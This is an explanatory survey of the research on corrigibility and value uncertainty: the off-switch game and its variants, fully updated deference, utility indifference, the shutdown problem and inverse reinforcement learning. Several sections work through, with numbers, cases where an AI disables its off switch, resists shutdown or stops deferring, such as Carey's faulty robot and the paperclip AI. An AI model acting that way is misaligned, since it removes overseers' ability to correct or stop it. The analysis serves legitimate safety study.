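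Adding a constant to u₁ still doesn't change the agent's choice, but multiplying u₁ by 3 has the same effect as tripling the odds that u₁ is right. The probabilities therefore don't determine a choice until someone has set the units of each candidate utility function. Watching the owner can't show which units are right, since u₁ and 3u₁ predict the same behaviour in every situation. But the units hardly matter once evidence has made the agent nearly sure which candidate is right.

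Moral philosophers have the same problem when they ask what someone should do if she is unsure which moral theory is true. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) recommend averaging over the theories when their units can be compared, but think that often the units can't be. One could try to set the units by finding a case that two theories agree on. Utilitarianism adds up everyone's wellbeing, while prioritarianism gives extra weight to people who have less. Suppose the prioritarian adds up the square roots of the number of years each person lives. Both theories imply that saving two identical people is twice as good as saving one, so we could let the value of saving the second person be the same on both.

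If a drug gives a 16-year-old nine more years of life, the utilitarian gain is 9 and the prioritarian gain is √25 − √16 = 1, so one prioritarian unit equals nine utilitarian units. If the patient is 64, the prioritarian gain is √73 − √64, or about 0.54, so one prioritarian unit equals about 17 utilitarian units. The exchange rate depends on the patient's age, so the shared judgement doesn't give the theories a common scale.

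### Ways of weighing the candidates

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord give an example with two equally probable theories:

| | Theory 1 | Theory 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 9 | 90 |
| C | 0 | 100 |

If we use the numbers as written, C has a higher average than B (50 to 49.5), but only because Theory 2's utilities happen to be written in larger numbers.

The rule known as "my favourite theory" avoids the problem by following the most probable theory and ignoring the rest. If Theory 1 is slightly more probable it picks A, and if Theory 2 is slightly more probable it picks C. It never picks B, which is nearly the best option on both. It can even pick an option that is probably the worst. Suppose one theory, with probability 35%, ranks three options X, Y, Z from best to worst, a second with 34% ranks them Y, Z, X, and a third with 31% ranks them Z, Y, X. The rule picks X, which has a 65%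 probability of being the worst option. The rule also depends on how we count theories. If we split the first theory into two trivially different versions, neither is the favourite any more and the rule picks Y.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord prefer the Borda rule for theories that only rank options. In its simplest form, an option gets a point for each option below it in a theory's ranking, weighted by the theory's probability. Y then scores 134, Z 96 and X 70. But the Borda rule doesn't count how much better one option is than another, so it gives a three-way tie in the table above.

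Range normalisation, which Ted Lockhart proposed in 2000, uses those sizes. It rescales the theories so that they all give the same value to their best option and the same value to their worst. In the table, Theory 2's values become 0, 9 and 10, and B wins with an average of 9, compared with 5 for each of the others.

Lockhart did the rescaling separately for each decision. When there are only two options, this gives every theory that prefers one of them the same gap between them, so the agent chooses the option preferred by theories with more total probability, however little is at stake on those theories. Suppose three equally probable theories rank the options A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Offered two options at a time, the agent chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic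 comparisons*, prove that every method of this statistical kind can produce such cycles if it rescales within each decision. They would instead set the units once, across all the decisions the agent might face.

Range normalisation still has a problem when applied across all decisions. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord imagine Sophie, who is 99% sure of a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from forcing 10 billion people to live in agony up to saving 10 billion lives. She gives the other 1% to an absolutist theory on which every act is either permissible or wrong, and all wrong acts are about equally bad. A murderer comes to her door, and she could save her family by lying. On the absolutist theory, lying is about as bad as any act can be, so range normalisation makes it count as much as forcing 10 billion people to live in agony. Sophie therefore must not lie, even if she gives the absolutist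 theory a probability of only 0.000001%.

Variance normalisation rescales each theory's values so that all theories have the same variance, the average squared distance from the mean. It therefore depends on the values of all the options, not just the highest and lowest. Suppose there are 100 options, and one theory gives 1 to half of them and 0 to the rest. Another gives 1 to one option, 0 to another and 0.5 to the other 98. Their ranges are equal, but their standard deviations (the square roots of the variances) are 0.5 and about 0.07. Relative to the first theory, differences on the second therefore count about seven times as much under variance normalisation as under range normalisation. This reduces the influence of theories like Sophie's absolutism.

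The argument for variance is that equally probable theories should get "equal say". Cotton-Barratt and colleagues define "equal say" in two ways and find that variance is the only method that follows from reasonable conditions under both definitions, though they call their conclusion tentative. Stuart Armstrong, who worked on the problem with them, writes in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that the search for a principled method in a sense failed, because none was clearly the best.

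Variance also depends on which options we count and how much weight each gets. Suppose a theory gives 1 to options of one kind and 0 to all others. If half of all options are of that kind, the two values are 2 standard deviations apart. If only one in a hundred is, they are about 10 standard deviations apart. A designer who lists different possible options can therefore get an agent that makes different choices.

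A moral parliament uses bargaining instead of rescaling. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord suggested imagining that each theory sends delegates to a parliament in proportion to its probability, and that the delegates negotiate over what to do. One model of this is the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the parties' gains over what they would get without a deal. Take u₁ and u₂ again, and suppose no deal is worth 0 on both. If the delegates agree on a lottery that gives A with probability *p*, the product is *p* × 2(1 − *p*), which is highest at *p* = ½. Multiplying u₁ by 3 triples the product for every *p*, so the best *p* is still ½. Delegates can also trade across decisions, conceding those where they have little at stake in return for getting their way where they have more.

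The weakness of bargaining is that the result depends on what happens if the delegates don't agree. If the default is B instead, u₂ already has its best outcome and its delegates will accept nothing else, so the agent does B. If the default is A, it does A. Armstrong also notes that, unless one candidate dictates, any method that always reaches an efficient outcome violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, so adding an option can change how the agent ranks two others. Every such method is also vulnerable to lying. This matters little inside a single agent, which already knows its candidates' utility functions, but more when the candidates come from different people.

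### Leaving preferences incomplete

The agent could also avoid weighing the candidates against each other by preferring one option to another only if the first is at least as good on every candidate and better on at least one. Units then don't matter, because multiplying a candidate by 3 doesn't change how it ranks the options. But under this rule the agent has no preference between A and B in the example with u₁ and u₂, and the drone has no preference among its three deliveries.

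In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley argues that advanced AI shouldn't have a utility function, because some goals can't be reduced to one another. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) defends utility functions, arguing that an agent with incomplete preferences may have no most preferred outcome to choose.

Such an agent can also make a series of trades that leaves it worse off. An option written (4, 1) is worth 4 under one candidate utility function and 1 under the other. The agent has no preference between (4, 1) and (1, 4), so it may swap the first for the second. It has no preference between (1, 4) and (3, 0) either, so it may swap again and end up with less than it started with under both candidates. It can avoid this by choosing a whole policy at the start, or by refusing any option worse than one it has already given up.

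The best argument for incomplete preferences is that people have them. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) studies what happens when someone has to choose between options she can't compare. Suppose she has two utility functions, and one option is better than the other by 5 on the first function but worse by 3 on the second. If the weight she gives each function varies around one half from one occasion to the next, with a standard deviation of 0.1, she picks this option about 89% of the time. She would pick it every time if it were better on both functions.

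A machine that assumes she has a single utility function will treat the other 11% of her choices as mistakes. If it is also certain what she wants, it will have no reason to let her decide. Benavoli and colleagues think the usual way of training language models on human preferences has this flaw, because people have to say which of two answers is better and can't say that they are incomparable. When people can give that reply, a machine can learn several utility functions. In a simulation, Benavoli and colleagues' method recovered two hidden functions from 100 choices among 60 options, apart from differences that wouldn't affect the choices.

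"Requires" is too strong for this part of Benavoli and colleagues' argument. A weight that varies from choice to choice amounts to a probability distribution over utility functions. A machine could therefore represent it with Dewey's pool, average over the utility functions and keep complete preferences. In Benavoli and colleagues' own results, the machine that never lets her decide is one with no uncertainty about what she wants. The pool would not, however, distinguish someone whose weights the machine hasn't learned from someone who has no settled weights.

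The "non-Archimedean" utilities in Benavoli and colleagues' title break the continuity condition of the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem. Suppose a robot gets a bonus for obeying its owner's instruction to shut down or stay on, on top of the utility of its tasks. If disobeying could gain it up to 10 on each task, a bonus of 25 outweighs the most it could gain from two tasks but not from three, and no finite bonus is enough for every number of tasks. An infinite bonus makes all obedient options infinitely good, so the robot can't choose between them. Benavoli and colleagues therefore use a lexicographic utility, which compares options on obedience first and considers the tasks only to break ties.

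This removes the need for a common scale, because no amount of success at the tasks can make up for disobedience. But it also means that the smallest difference in the first comparison decides the choice. Benavoli and colleagues give the example of a robot that puts "do not kill" above fetching coffee, and so refuses to drive to the shop because driving always carries some risk of killing someone. They think an instruction to shut down is clear enough to avoid this problem. However, in their model the robot either obeys or doesn't. If its actions differed even slightly in the probability that it would obey, it would work only on raising that probability and never get to its tasks.

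### What makes a candidate the right one

To calculate P(U | h), the probability that U is the right utility function, the agent needs to know what "right" means. Suppose the drone's owner orders a doughnut, and the drone had given equal prior probability to two candidates: he values doughnuts more, or he values salads more. If the right candidate is the one that matches his present preferences, the probability of his ordering a doughnut might be 90% under the first candidate and 10% under the second. The order then raises the probability of the first candidate to 0.9. If the right candidate is the one that matches what he would favour after careful thought, the order is weaker evidence, because many people who would favour salads on reflection still order doughnuts. If the 10% becomes 70%, the probability of the first candidate rises only to 0.56. If the right candidate is the one the drone's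 designers intended, the order may be no evidence at all.

Using facts about people assumes that those facts exist before the agent looks for them. *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* argues that people talk about their values as something they can be wrong about, as when someone says "I thought I wanted X". A commenter on the post disagrees, giving the example of someone who tries escamoles, a dish of ant larvae, for the first time and likes them. He has learned what they are like to eat, but it isn't clear that he liked them all along. The commenter thinks people's values change as they get older, and people mistake this change for discovering what they valued before.

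The designers' intentions are also hard to pin down. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a machine that sets out to cure cancer by stealing resources and kidnapping people for experiments. Its designers didn't intend that, but they couldn't have listed everything they didn't intend, and in many situations they may have had no intention at all. They also have to build the machine to act on their intentions, because it could understand them and still not follow them. People know that natural selection made sex pleasurable because it leads to reproduction, for example, but they use contraceptives anyway.

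Bostrom suggested asking what the operators would conclude if they had more information and more time to think. This could cover questions nobody has considered yet, and it allows for people being wrong about what they want. But nobody can observe what the operators would conclude, so the evidence is always indirect. The answer could also depend on which arguments they heard first. Soares and Fallenstein regard the problem as still mostly philosophical.

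How much the agent should give up for evidence also depends on whether there is a fact to find. The calendar was worth 3 to the drone because the owner already wanted his sandwich in one place or the other. If he has no preference yet, the drone cannot discover one by asking him, and the question may lead him to form one.

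## When an uncertain agent lets someone else decide

A drone that checks its owner's calendar still chooses where to fly. It could instead propose a delivery and let him approve or refuse it. Letting someone else decide matters most when refusing means switching the agent off. An agent with a fixed utility function usually has a reason to prevent that, because, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, examines whether uncertainty about the utility function could remove that reason.

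### The off-switch game

A robot is considering an action that is worth U to a person. She knows U and the robot doesn't, but the robot aims to maximize her utility. It moves first and has three options. It can act at once, for example after disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce the action and wait, so that she can allow it or switch the robot off.

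| | She would allow it | She would switch the robot off |
|---|---|---|
| Act | U | U |
| Wait | U | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Let π(U) be the probability that she allows an action worth U. Waiting is then worth E[π(U)U] on average. Without her, the best the robot can get is the larger of E[U] and 0. Its incentive to wait is the difference:

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0)

A rational person allows the action if U is at least 0 and switches the robot off if it is less. With such a person, Δ is never negative:

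1. Whatever U is, waiting yields max(U, 0), because she stops the action exactly when it would do harm.
2. max(U, 0) is at least U, and it is at least 0.
3. Its average is therefore at least E[U] and at least 0, so Δ ≥ 0.
4. If U could be positive and could be negative, waiting sometimes avoids a harm that acting would cause, and sometimes gains a benefit that switching off would miss. Then Δ > 0.

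Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, switching off is worth 0, and waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If the robot is 95% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9 and waiting is worth 9.5. The incentive to wait shrinks as the robot grows more confident, but disappears only when the robot is certain.

The result depends on the link between U and her decision. If lightning tripped the switch half the time regardless of U, waiting would be worth only half as much as acting, and the robot would do better to disable the switch. An agent that can never get evidence about its utility function behaves as if it were certain of the average of the possible functions, but the robot can learn about U from her decision.

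### A person who makes mistakes

Now suppose that she judges correctly with probability *q*. In the first example, waiting is worth

0.6 × *q* × 10 − 0.4 × (1 − *q*) × 10 = 10*q* − 4

which is more than 2 only if *q* is above 0.6. If the robot is 95% sure that the action is good, *q* must be above 0.95. When the possible gain and loss are equal, the robot waits only if she is more likely to be right than it is.

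People make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with π(U) = 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means noisier choices. With 10 at stake, she is right 73% of the time when β = 10, and waiting for her is worth 3.3. When β = 30, she is right 58% of the time and waiting is worth 1.8, which is less than acting immediately, so the robot acts without her. This can be the better design when the person is unreliable, as with a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the child switch it off.

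*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs the robot might hold and any pattern of human mistakes. The robot's choice depends on five numbers: the probability that the action is good, the average gain if it is good, the average loss if it is bad, and how often the human judges correctly in each case. Waiting is better than acting when the harm she prevents by correct refusals exceeds the benefit she loses by wrong ones. In the first example, the robot should wait for someone who stops every harmful action unless she also stops more than two thirds of the good ones. It should also wait for someone who allows every good action, even if she stops only a tenth of the bad ones, because wrongly allowing an action leaves the robot no worse off than if it had acted at once. Wrong approvals matter more when the robot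 would otherwise have switched itself off.

A confident robot may tolerate very few wrong refusals. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives the example of Rob, an assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the hotel is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40, and asking first is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. If her answer is wrong with probability ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so Rob books without asking once ε is above about 1.2%. An error rate that high is easy to imagine, since Alice might mishear the question, lie or not know what she wants.

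Rob could still learn from Alice's answer, since at an error rate of 2% a refusal would mean an 84% chance that she dislikes the hotel. But Rob would do better to book it anyway, because a hotel she likes is worth 45 on average and one she dislikes is worth −5. By Rob's calculation, then, her answer does harm only if Rob is bound by it. The theorem that free information never hurts applies only to hearing the answer. It also assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly, and Neth doubts that real AI agents will meet either condition.

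Rob's decision depends on its prior. Designers make robots uncertain because nobody can write down the right utility function, but Neth suspects that the right prior over utility functions is just as hard to write down. Making the robot as unsure as possible doesn't solve the problem. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' calculations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. A robot that is less sure than it should be makes poor proposals, and the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from.

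Asking can also take the person's time. In the first example the robot would ask if that time were worth at most 4, but at 95% confidence, only if it were worth at most 0.5. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) lists free feedback, a rational person and a game played only once as assumptions behind the original result, and shows that a small change to any of the three can produce a robot that doesn't defer. If the same action comes up every day, for instance, the robot learns from one reliable answer whether the action is good and gains nothing by asking again. Freedman and Gleave suggest treating deference as a matter of degree, since an agent that nearly always defers might still avoid the worst outcomes.

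### When the robot is wrong about what it is learning

So far the robot has had a correct description of the problem, even if it lacked some facts. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) studies a robot whose description may contain a bug. The robot has a plan worth 2 − 52θ to the person, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only she knows which. The plan is therefore worth either 2 or −50, and a safe alternative is worth 1. In one robot out of ten, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus, so that robot calculates that the plan is worth either 2 or 54.

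The faulty robot is still uncertain about θ, but it prefers the plan for both values, so it follows the plan whatever she does, even if she orders it to shut down. In 5% of cases the robot is faulty and θ is 1. She then loses 50, which lowers her average by 2.5. Since she can never gain more than 2, she loses on average whatever orders she gives.

Carey also considers a robot with a hard-coded rule to shut down when ordered. The human can then order the safe alternative and shut the robot down if it disobeys. Her payoff is 1 with a working robot and 0 with a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But a faulty robot will avoid the shutdown switch if it can find a way to. Carey therefore wants the robot to have a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, and no incentive to remove that module even when the rest of its code is wrong.

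*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) had already given a cruder example. Programmers tell an agent to maximise people's inner satisfaction, expecting to correct it by telling it when they are dissatisfied. The agent investigates whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more. It would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people, because it is uncertain only about which drug to use.

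### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that if there were other sources, the robot might disable the switch, learn from them and then decide for itself. In the first example, if the human judges correctly 90% of the time, waiting is worth 5. If the robot could instead disable its switch and then learn for certain whether U is positive by watching her for a week, that would be worth 6.

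Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry on an AI alignment reference site, makes this a general objection. An AI no longer gains by deferring to people once it has learned all it can from them. Designers might hope to persuade it to accept shutdown because they know something about its goal that it doesn't, but it would do even better to learn that from them and then carry on without them.

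Russell and his colleagues proved something similar in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017), but don't regard it as a defect. In their model, a person gives a robot a series of orders, and the robot infers her preferences from them. Obeying every order is the best policy if and only if she is perfectly rational. If she sometimes makes mistakes, a robot whose estimate converges on her true preferences ends up obeying only the orders that are best for her, and then does better for her than a robot that always obeys. On this view, a self-driving car should give up control to an owner who thinks it is going too fast in the snow, but not to a child who turns on manual mode by accident.

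This is a good reply if the robot has learned the right utility function. Even then, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note, an off switch can be useful because the person may know facts about the world that the robot doesn't. But the objection is mainly about robots that have learned the wrong one. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI that sets out to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. Because it is unsure only about the colour, it has a reason to ask people about that, but once it knows the answer it has no reason to let anyone stop it. People most need an off switch when every utility function the AI considers is wrong, and uncertainty among those functions can't give it a reason to leave the switch alone.

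Milli and colleagues find that a robot obeys too little if its model leaves out something the person cares about, and too much if its model includes irrelevant features. They advise designers to err towards the richer model and towards obedience. They also propose a test for missing features. A robot that uses the preferences that best explain the person's orders, with no prior, should obey nearly all first orders. If it often disobeys them, its model is probably missing something, and it should defer to the person.

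A related test compares the person's orders with the robot's predictions, and has the robot defer permanently if the predictions are poor. Carey describes a robot that would pass this test and still go wrong. The robot can't distinguish a better action from a worse one and treats them as the same action. The person always orders the better one, so the robot's predictions all count as correct. When the robot begins to choose for itself, it always performs the worse one. If the better action is shutting down, the robot will never shut down again.

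### When neither knows everything

A person may also know less than the robot about what it is proposing. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, illustrate this with the File Deletion Game. Someone asks an AI assistant to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth:

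| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks before running the code. On version 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth 2 on average, so she approves. The overall average is (0 + 2)/2 = 1. Suppose instead that the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, and that she approves only on version 2.0. The average is then (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4. This second pair of policies is the only optimal one, even though she is perfectly rational and both want the same thing. If she knows the assistant's policy, she can also infer from its question that the code is modern.

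If she knew everything that the assistant knows, it could always ask and lose nothing, as in the original game. If the assistant knew everything that she knows, it would never need to ask. One might therefore expect the assistant to ask more often when she is better informed, but the opposite can happen. In a second version of the game there are three equally likely versions of the operating system and two equally likely types of code:

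| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If she can see only the first digit of the version number, the best policy is always to ask. She approves on 2.0 and refuses otherwise, for an average of 1. Running type A without asking would gain 1 on version 1.0 but lose 2 on version 1.1, so it isn't worthwhile.

Now suppose she can see the full version number. If the assistant always asks, she approves on 1.1 as well, because type B's gain of 3 outweighs type A's loss of 2, and the average rises to 7/6. Since she now approves type A on 1.1 anyway, running it without asking adds no further loss there and gains 1 on version 1.0, which raises the average to 4/3. So the optimal assistant stops asking about type A because she knows more.

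Garber and colleagues show that better information can make the assistant ask less often, even if the person it asks infers nothing from its questions. Letting the assistant send messages doesn't reliably help either. If it can tell the person everything it has observed, always asking is optimal again. But if it can communicate only a limited amount, adding one possible message can make an assistant that always asked almost never ask.

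The assistant's policy is by definition the best one for her payoffs in the model, but Garber and colleagues argue that those payoffs may leave out some of what she cares about. A designer might then accept a lower payoff in return for an assistant that asks more often.

### Making shutdown neither better nor worse

An older approach leaves the agent certain of its utility function and adjusts the payoff for shutting down. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) describes an AI with explosives attached and a person holding the detonator. The AI would normally try to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person, but not if it were indifferent to whether the explosives went off.

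Soares and colleagues call the general task the shutdown problem. They want a utility function that makes an agent shut down when someone presses a button, gives it no incentive to prevent or cause the button press, makes it build only successors with the same shutdown behavior, and otherwise leaves it to pursue its normal goal. The obvious approach is to use the normal utility function if nobody presses the button and one that rewards shutting down if somebody does, but it is difficult to set the size of the reward.

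Suppose an agent gets 10 from its work if it keeps running, the chance that someone presses the button is 30%, and shutting down after a press is worth *c*. Leaving the button alone is then worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3*c*. If the agent can block the button but gets 1 less from its work by doing so, blocking is worth 9, which is better than leaving the button alone when *c* is below about 6.7. The agent may also be able to behave badly enough to raise the chance of a press to 90%, again getting 1 less from its work if it keeps running. Behaving badly is worth 0.1 × 9 + 0.9*c*, which is better than leaving the button alone when *c* is above about 10.2. At *c* = 10 the agent does neither. If neither action reduced what it gets from its work, 10 would be the only value of *c* that gave it no incentive to do either.

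Unlike the uncertain robot, an agent made indifferent in this way doesn't need to think the person pressing the button is right. But it also has no reason to keep the button working. If the button breaks and repairing it would lower the agent's utility by 1, the agent leaves it broken, while the uncertain robot in the first example would give up as much as 4 units of utility for a working switch.

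Indifference to shutdown is also fragile. Carey considers a robot that gets the same reward for shutting down as it expected from continuing once it reached the switch. The robot lets people shut it down if avoiding the switch would leave it slightly worse off, but it avoids the switch if it can gain slightly by doing so, perhaps by reusing the parts. Soares and colleagues found no utility function that met all their conditions.

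Newer proposals build acceptance of shutdown into the goal in other ways. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi ranks deference and keeping the switch available above the agent's task, much as Benavoli and colleagues rank obedience first. Nayebi proves that such an agent defers in the partially observable game. In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) looks for goals that give an agent no incentive to avoid shutdown or changes to its goal.

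In 2026 Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents to have no preference between histories of different lengths, so that they wouldn't try to make their own run longer. The agents choose a length at random, then do as well as they can within it. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that such agents earn less than ordinary ones. If a short run yields 1 coin and a long one yields 100, they average about 50, while an ordinary agent gets 100.

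### Whether a request changes the agent's choice

Thorstad also questions whether the shutdown problem is as hard as its formal treatments suggest, at least for agents whose actions would lead to catastrophe. Thorstad's targets include a 2024 theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about an agent that can prevent a shutdown button from being pressed, leave the button alone or press it. The theorem assumes that the agent cares only about what happens afterwards, not about whether it has tampered with the button. Under some standard conditions on its preferences, an agent that prefers what would happen with the button unpressed will reliably prevent it from being pressed.

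Thorstad replies that an agent's preferences can change once someone asks it to stop. A dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but may drop it when told to. For an AI, the request is evidence that carrying on would do harm. In the off-switch game, suppose a robot is 95% sure that an action is worth +10 rather than −10, and a person who is right 97% of the time asks it to stop. The chance that the action is good falls to about 37%, and the expected value of continuing is about −2.6, so the robot does better to shut down. An agent may also care about obeying such requests for their own sake, and then it isn't indifferent to tampering with the button after all.

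The argument from evidence works only if the request is strong enough evidence to change the agent's decision. Alice's refusal wasn't strong enough. A warning of catastrophe may be, because even a modest chance of a very large loss can outweigh the gains from carrying on. The argument also fails for Carey's faulty robot and the paperclip maker, because neither considers a utility function on which it should stop. Thorstad answers that anyone who expects catastrophe from agents like these must show that training is likely to produce them, which Thornley's theorem doesn't show.

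In a 2023 argument about training, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that gives the best behaviour in the situations it met in training. The agent then faces a new situation where it can either shut down or move to states that it can keep returning to. If it cares enough about the future, swapping the rewards of the shutdown state and one of those other states turns any reward function that favours shutting down into one that favours staying on. The more such states there are, the less likely the agent is to shut down.

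Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood. An agent that has learned not to steal garden snakes probably won't steal an albino snake just because it has never seen one. Agents could likewise apply what they have learned to shutdown requests, although Thorstad accepts that they may see few such requests in training and that including more could make the agents safer.

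## Inferring a utility function from behaviour

A robot that is unsure what its owner wants can learn by watching her. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published early algorithms for it in 2000. Learning the owner's reward function is more useful than copying her if the robot has to do better than she does, or act in places where nobody has watched her.

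### One update by hand

People make mistakes, so the robot needs a model of how someone's choices depend on her reward function. The usual model is that she is Boltzmann-rational, which means that better actions are exponentially more likely:

P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(s, b))

Here Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward, according to R, of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. The number β measures how reliably she picks the better action. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she almost always chooses the best action. In Bayesian IRL, which Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced in 2007, the robot starts with a prior over reward functions and multiplies it by the likelihood of each action it sees:

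P(R | actions) ∝ P(R) × Π P(a | s, R)

Suppose a robot watches the forager at her mushroom patch, where each day she can pick lightly or strip the patch and leave it bare for good. The robot knows that her discount factor is 0.9, β is 0.2 and picking lightly earns her 1. It thinks stripping is equally likely to earn her 5 or 10.

- If stripping earns 5, picking lightly is worth 10 in the long run and stripping is worth 5. She picks lightly with probability e²/(e² + e¹), or about 0.73.
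- If stripping earns 10, both actions are worth 10, and she picks lightly with probability 0.5.

On the first day she picks lightly, which raises the probability that stripping earns 5 from 0.5 to 0.73/(0.73 + 0.5), or about 0.59. After five days of light picking, it is about 0.87. The calculation assumes she is picking mushrooms for herself and not demonstrating for the robot.

### What behaviour leaves open

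The robot had only two candidate reward functions, so it could learn which was right by watching longer. If it considered every possible reward function, there would be some questions about the right one that it could not answer however long it watched.

As with any utility function, adding a constant to the rewards doesn't affect the forager's choices. Doubling every reward has the same effect on her choices as doubling β. If the robot doesn't know β, it can't tell from her choices whether she is careful with little at stake or careless with a lot at stake.

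A less obvious change is potential-based shaping, which Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell described in 1999. Pick any function φ that gives a number to each state, and let

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[φ(next state)] − φ(s)

Over a whole history the added terms cancel, except for the −φ of the starting state, which her choices don't affect. Let φ be 10 when the patch is full and 0 when it is bare. Picking lightly then earns 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0, and stripping earns 5 + 0 − 10 = −5.

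| | Original rewards | Shaped rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for picking lightly | 1 | 0 |
| Reward for stripping | 5 | −5 |
| Long-run value of picking lightly | 10 | 0 |
| Long-run value of stripping | 5 | −5 |

The long-run values differ by 5 in both columns, so for any given β the forager behaves the same way in both. But in one column she enjoys stripping the patch but holds back for the sake of later harvests, while in the other she dislikes stripping it and gets nothing from picking lightly.

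Reward functions can also agree in every situation the robot has observed and differ elsewhere. The robot can't learn whether the forager likes fishing by watching her at her patch. Observing her in more varied situations helps with this, and also helps tell shaped rewards from the original ones. At a patch that grows back overnight, she would usually strip it under the original rewards and pick lightly under the shaped ones. If someone always acts optimally, watching them under every possible set of rules for how states change leaves only the constant and the scale of their reward function unknown.

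### When the ambiguity does no harm

If the robot takes over the forager's own patch, it can use either column of the table, because picking lightly is best in both. The choice of column matters at the patch that grows back, where the robot loses 5 a day if it strips the patch and the shaped rewards are the true ones, and 4 a day if it picks lightly and the original rewards are true.

*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) turns this kind of comparison into a general method. It starts from the feasible set, every reward function that fits the evidence. Earlier work asked whether all the reward functions in the set are equivalent for the intended use. Lazzati and Metelli measure how much the user could lose if they aren't, and recommend the choice with the smallest worst-case loss. If the two columns were the only candidates and the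 robot had to do the same thing every day, it would pick lightly.

In an example of the method, a simulated person called Alice travels along a three-lane road and values passing balls at 0.7, squares at 0.1 and triangles at 0.2. She would get 0.39 more reward from always steering right than from always steering left. The program has to estimate this difference from only one demonstration and five comparisons. The reward functions that fit this feedback give differences from −0.62 to 1.02, so the program outputs the midpoint, 0.2, and a maximum error of 0.82. If it instead used an arbitrary reward function from the set, its estimate could be wrong by up to 1.64.

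The range includes negative numbers, so the feedback doesn't determine which way Alice prefers to steer. A program with a good prior might do better on average. The guarantee also fails if the true reward function isn't in the feasible set, which can happen when the program wrongly models how Alice's choices reflect what she wants.

### Goals or mistakes

Someone who loses a game of chess may have wanted to win and played badly, or wanted to lose and played well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that an observer can't settle such questions from behaviour alone, even knowing what the person would do in every situation.

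They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all her skill and all her biases. The observer knows her policy π and looks for pairs with p(R) = π. Every reward function belongs to such a pair, because one possible planner outputs π whatever the reward function is. Three of the pairs are especially simple:

- The planner ignores the reward function and always outputs π, and every action has a reward of 0.
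- The planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else.
- The planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else.

In the second pair she is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what she does, and in the third everything she does is a mistake. An observer that can't exclude any pair has no safe way to help her, because whatever policy it follows, some reward function makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

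Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by taking the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that outputs it, and show that this doesn't help:

1. Take any pair that fits, including the true one. Applying its planner to its reward function gives π, so a program for the pair needs only a little more code to output π.
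2. A little more code again turns π into any of the three simple pairs.
3. So none of the three is much longer than the shortest pair that fits.
4. Every pair also has an opposite, in which the reward function has the reverse sign and the planner reverses it back. This produces the same policy and costs only two minus signs.

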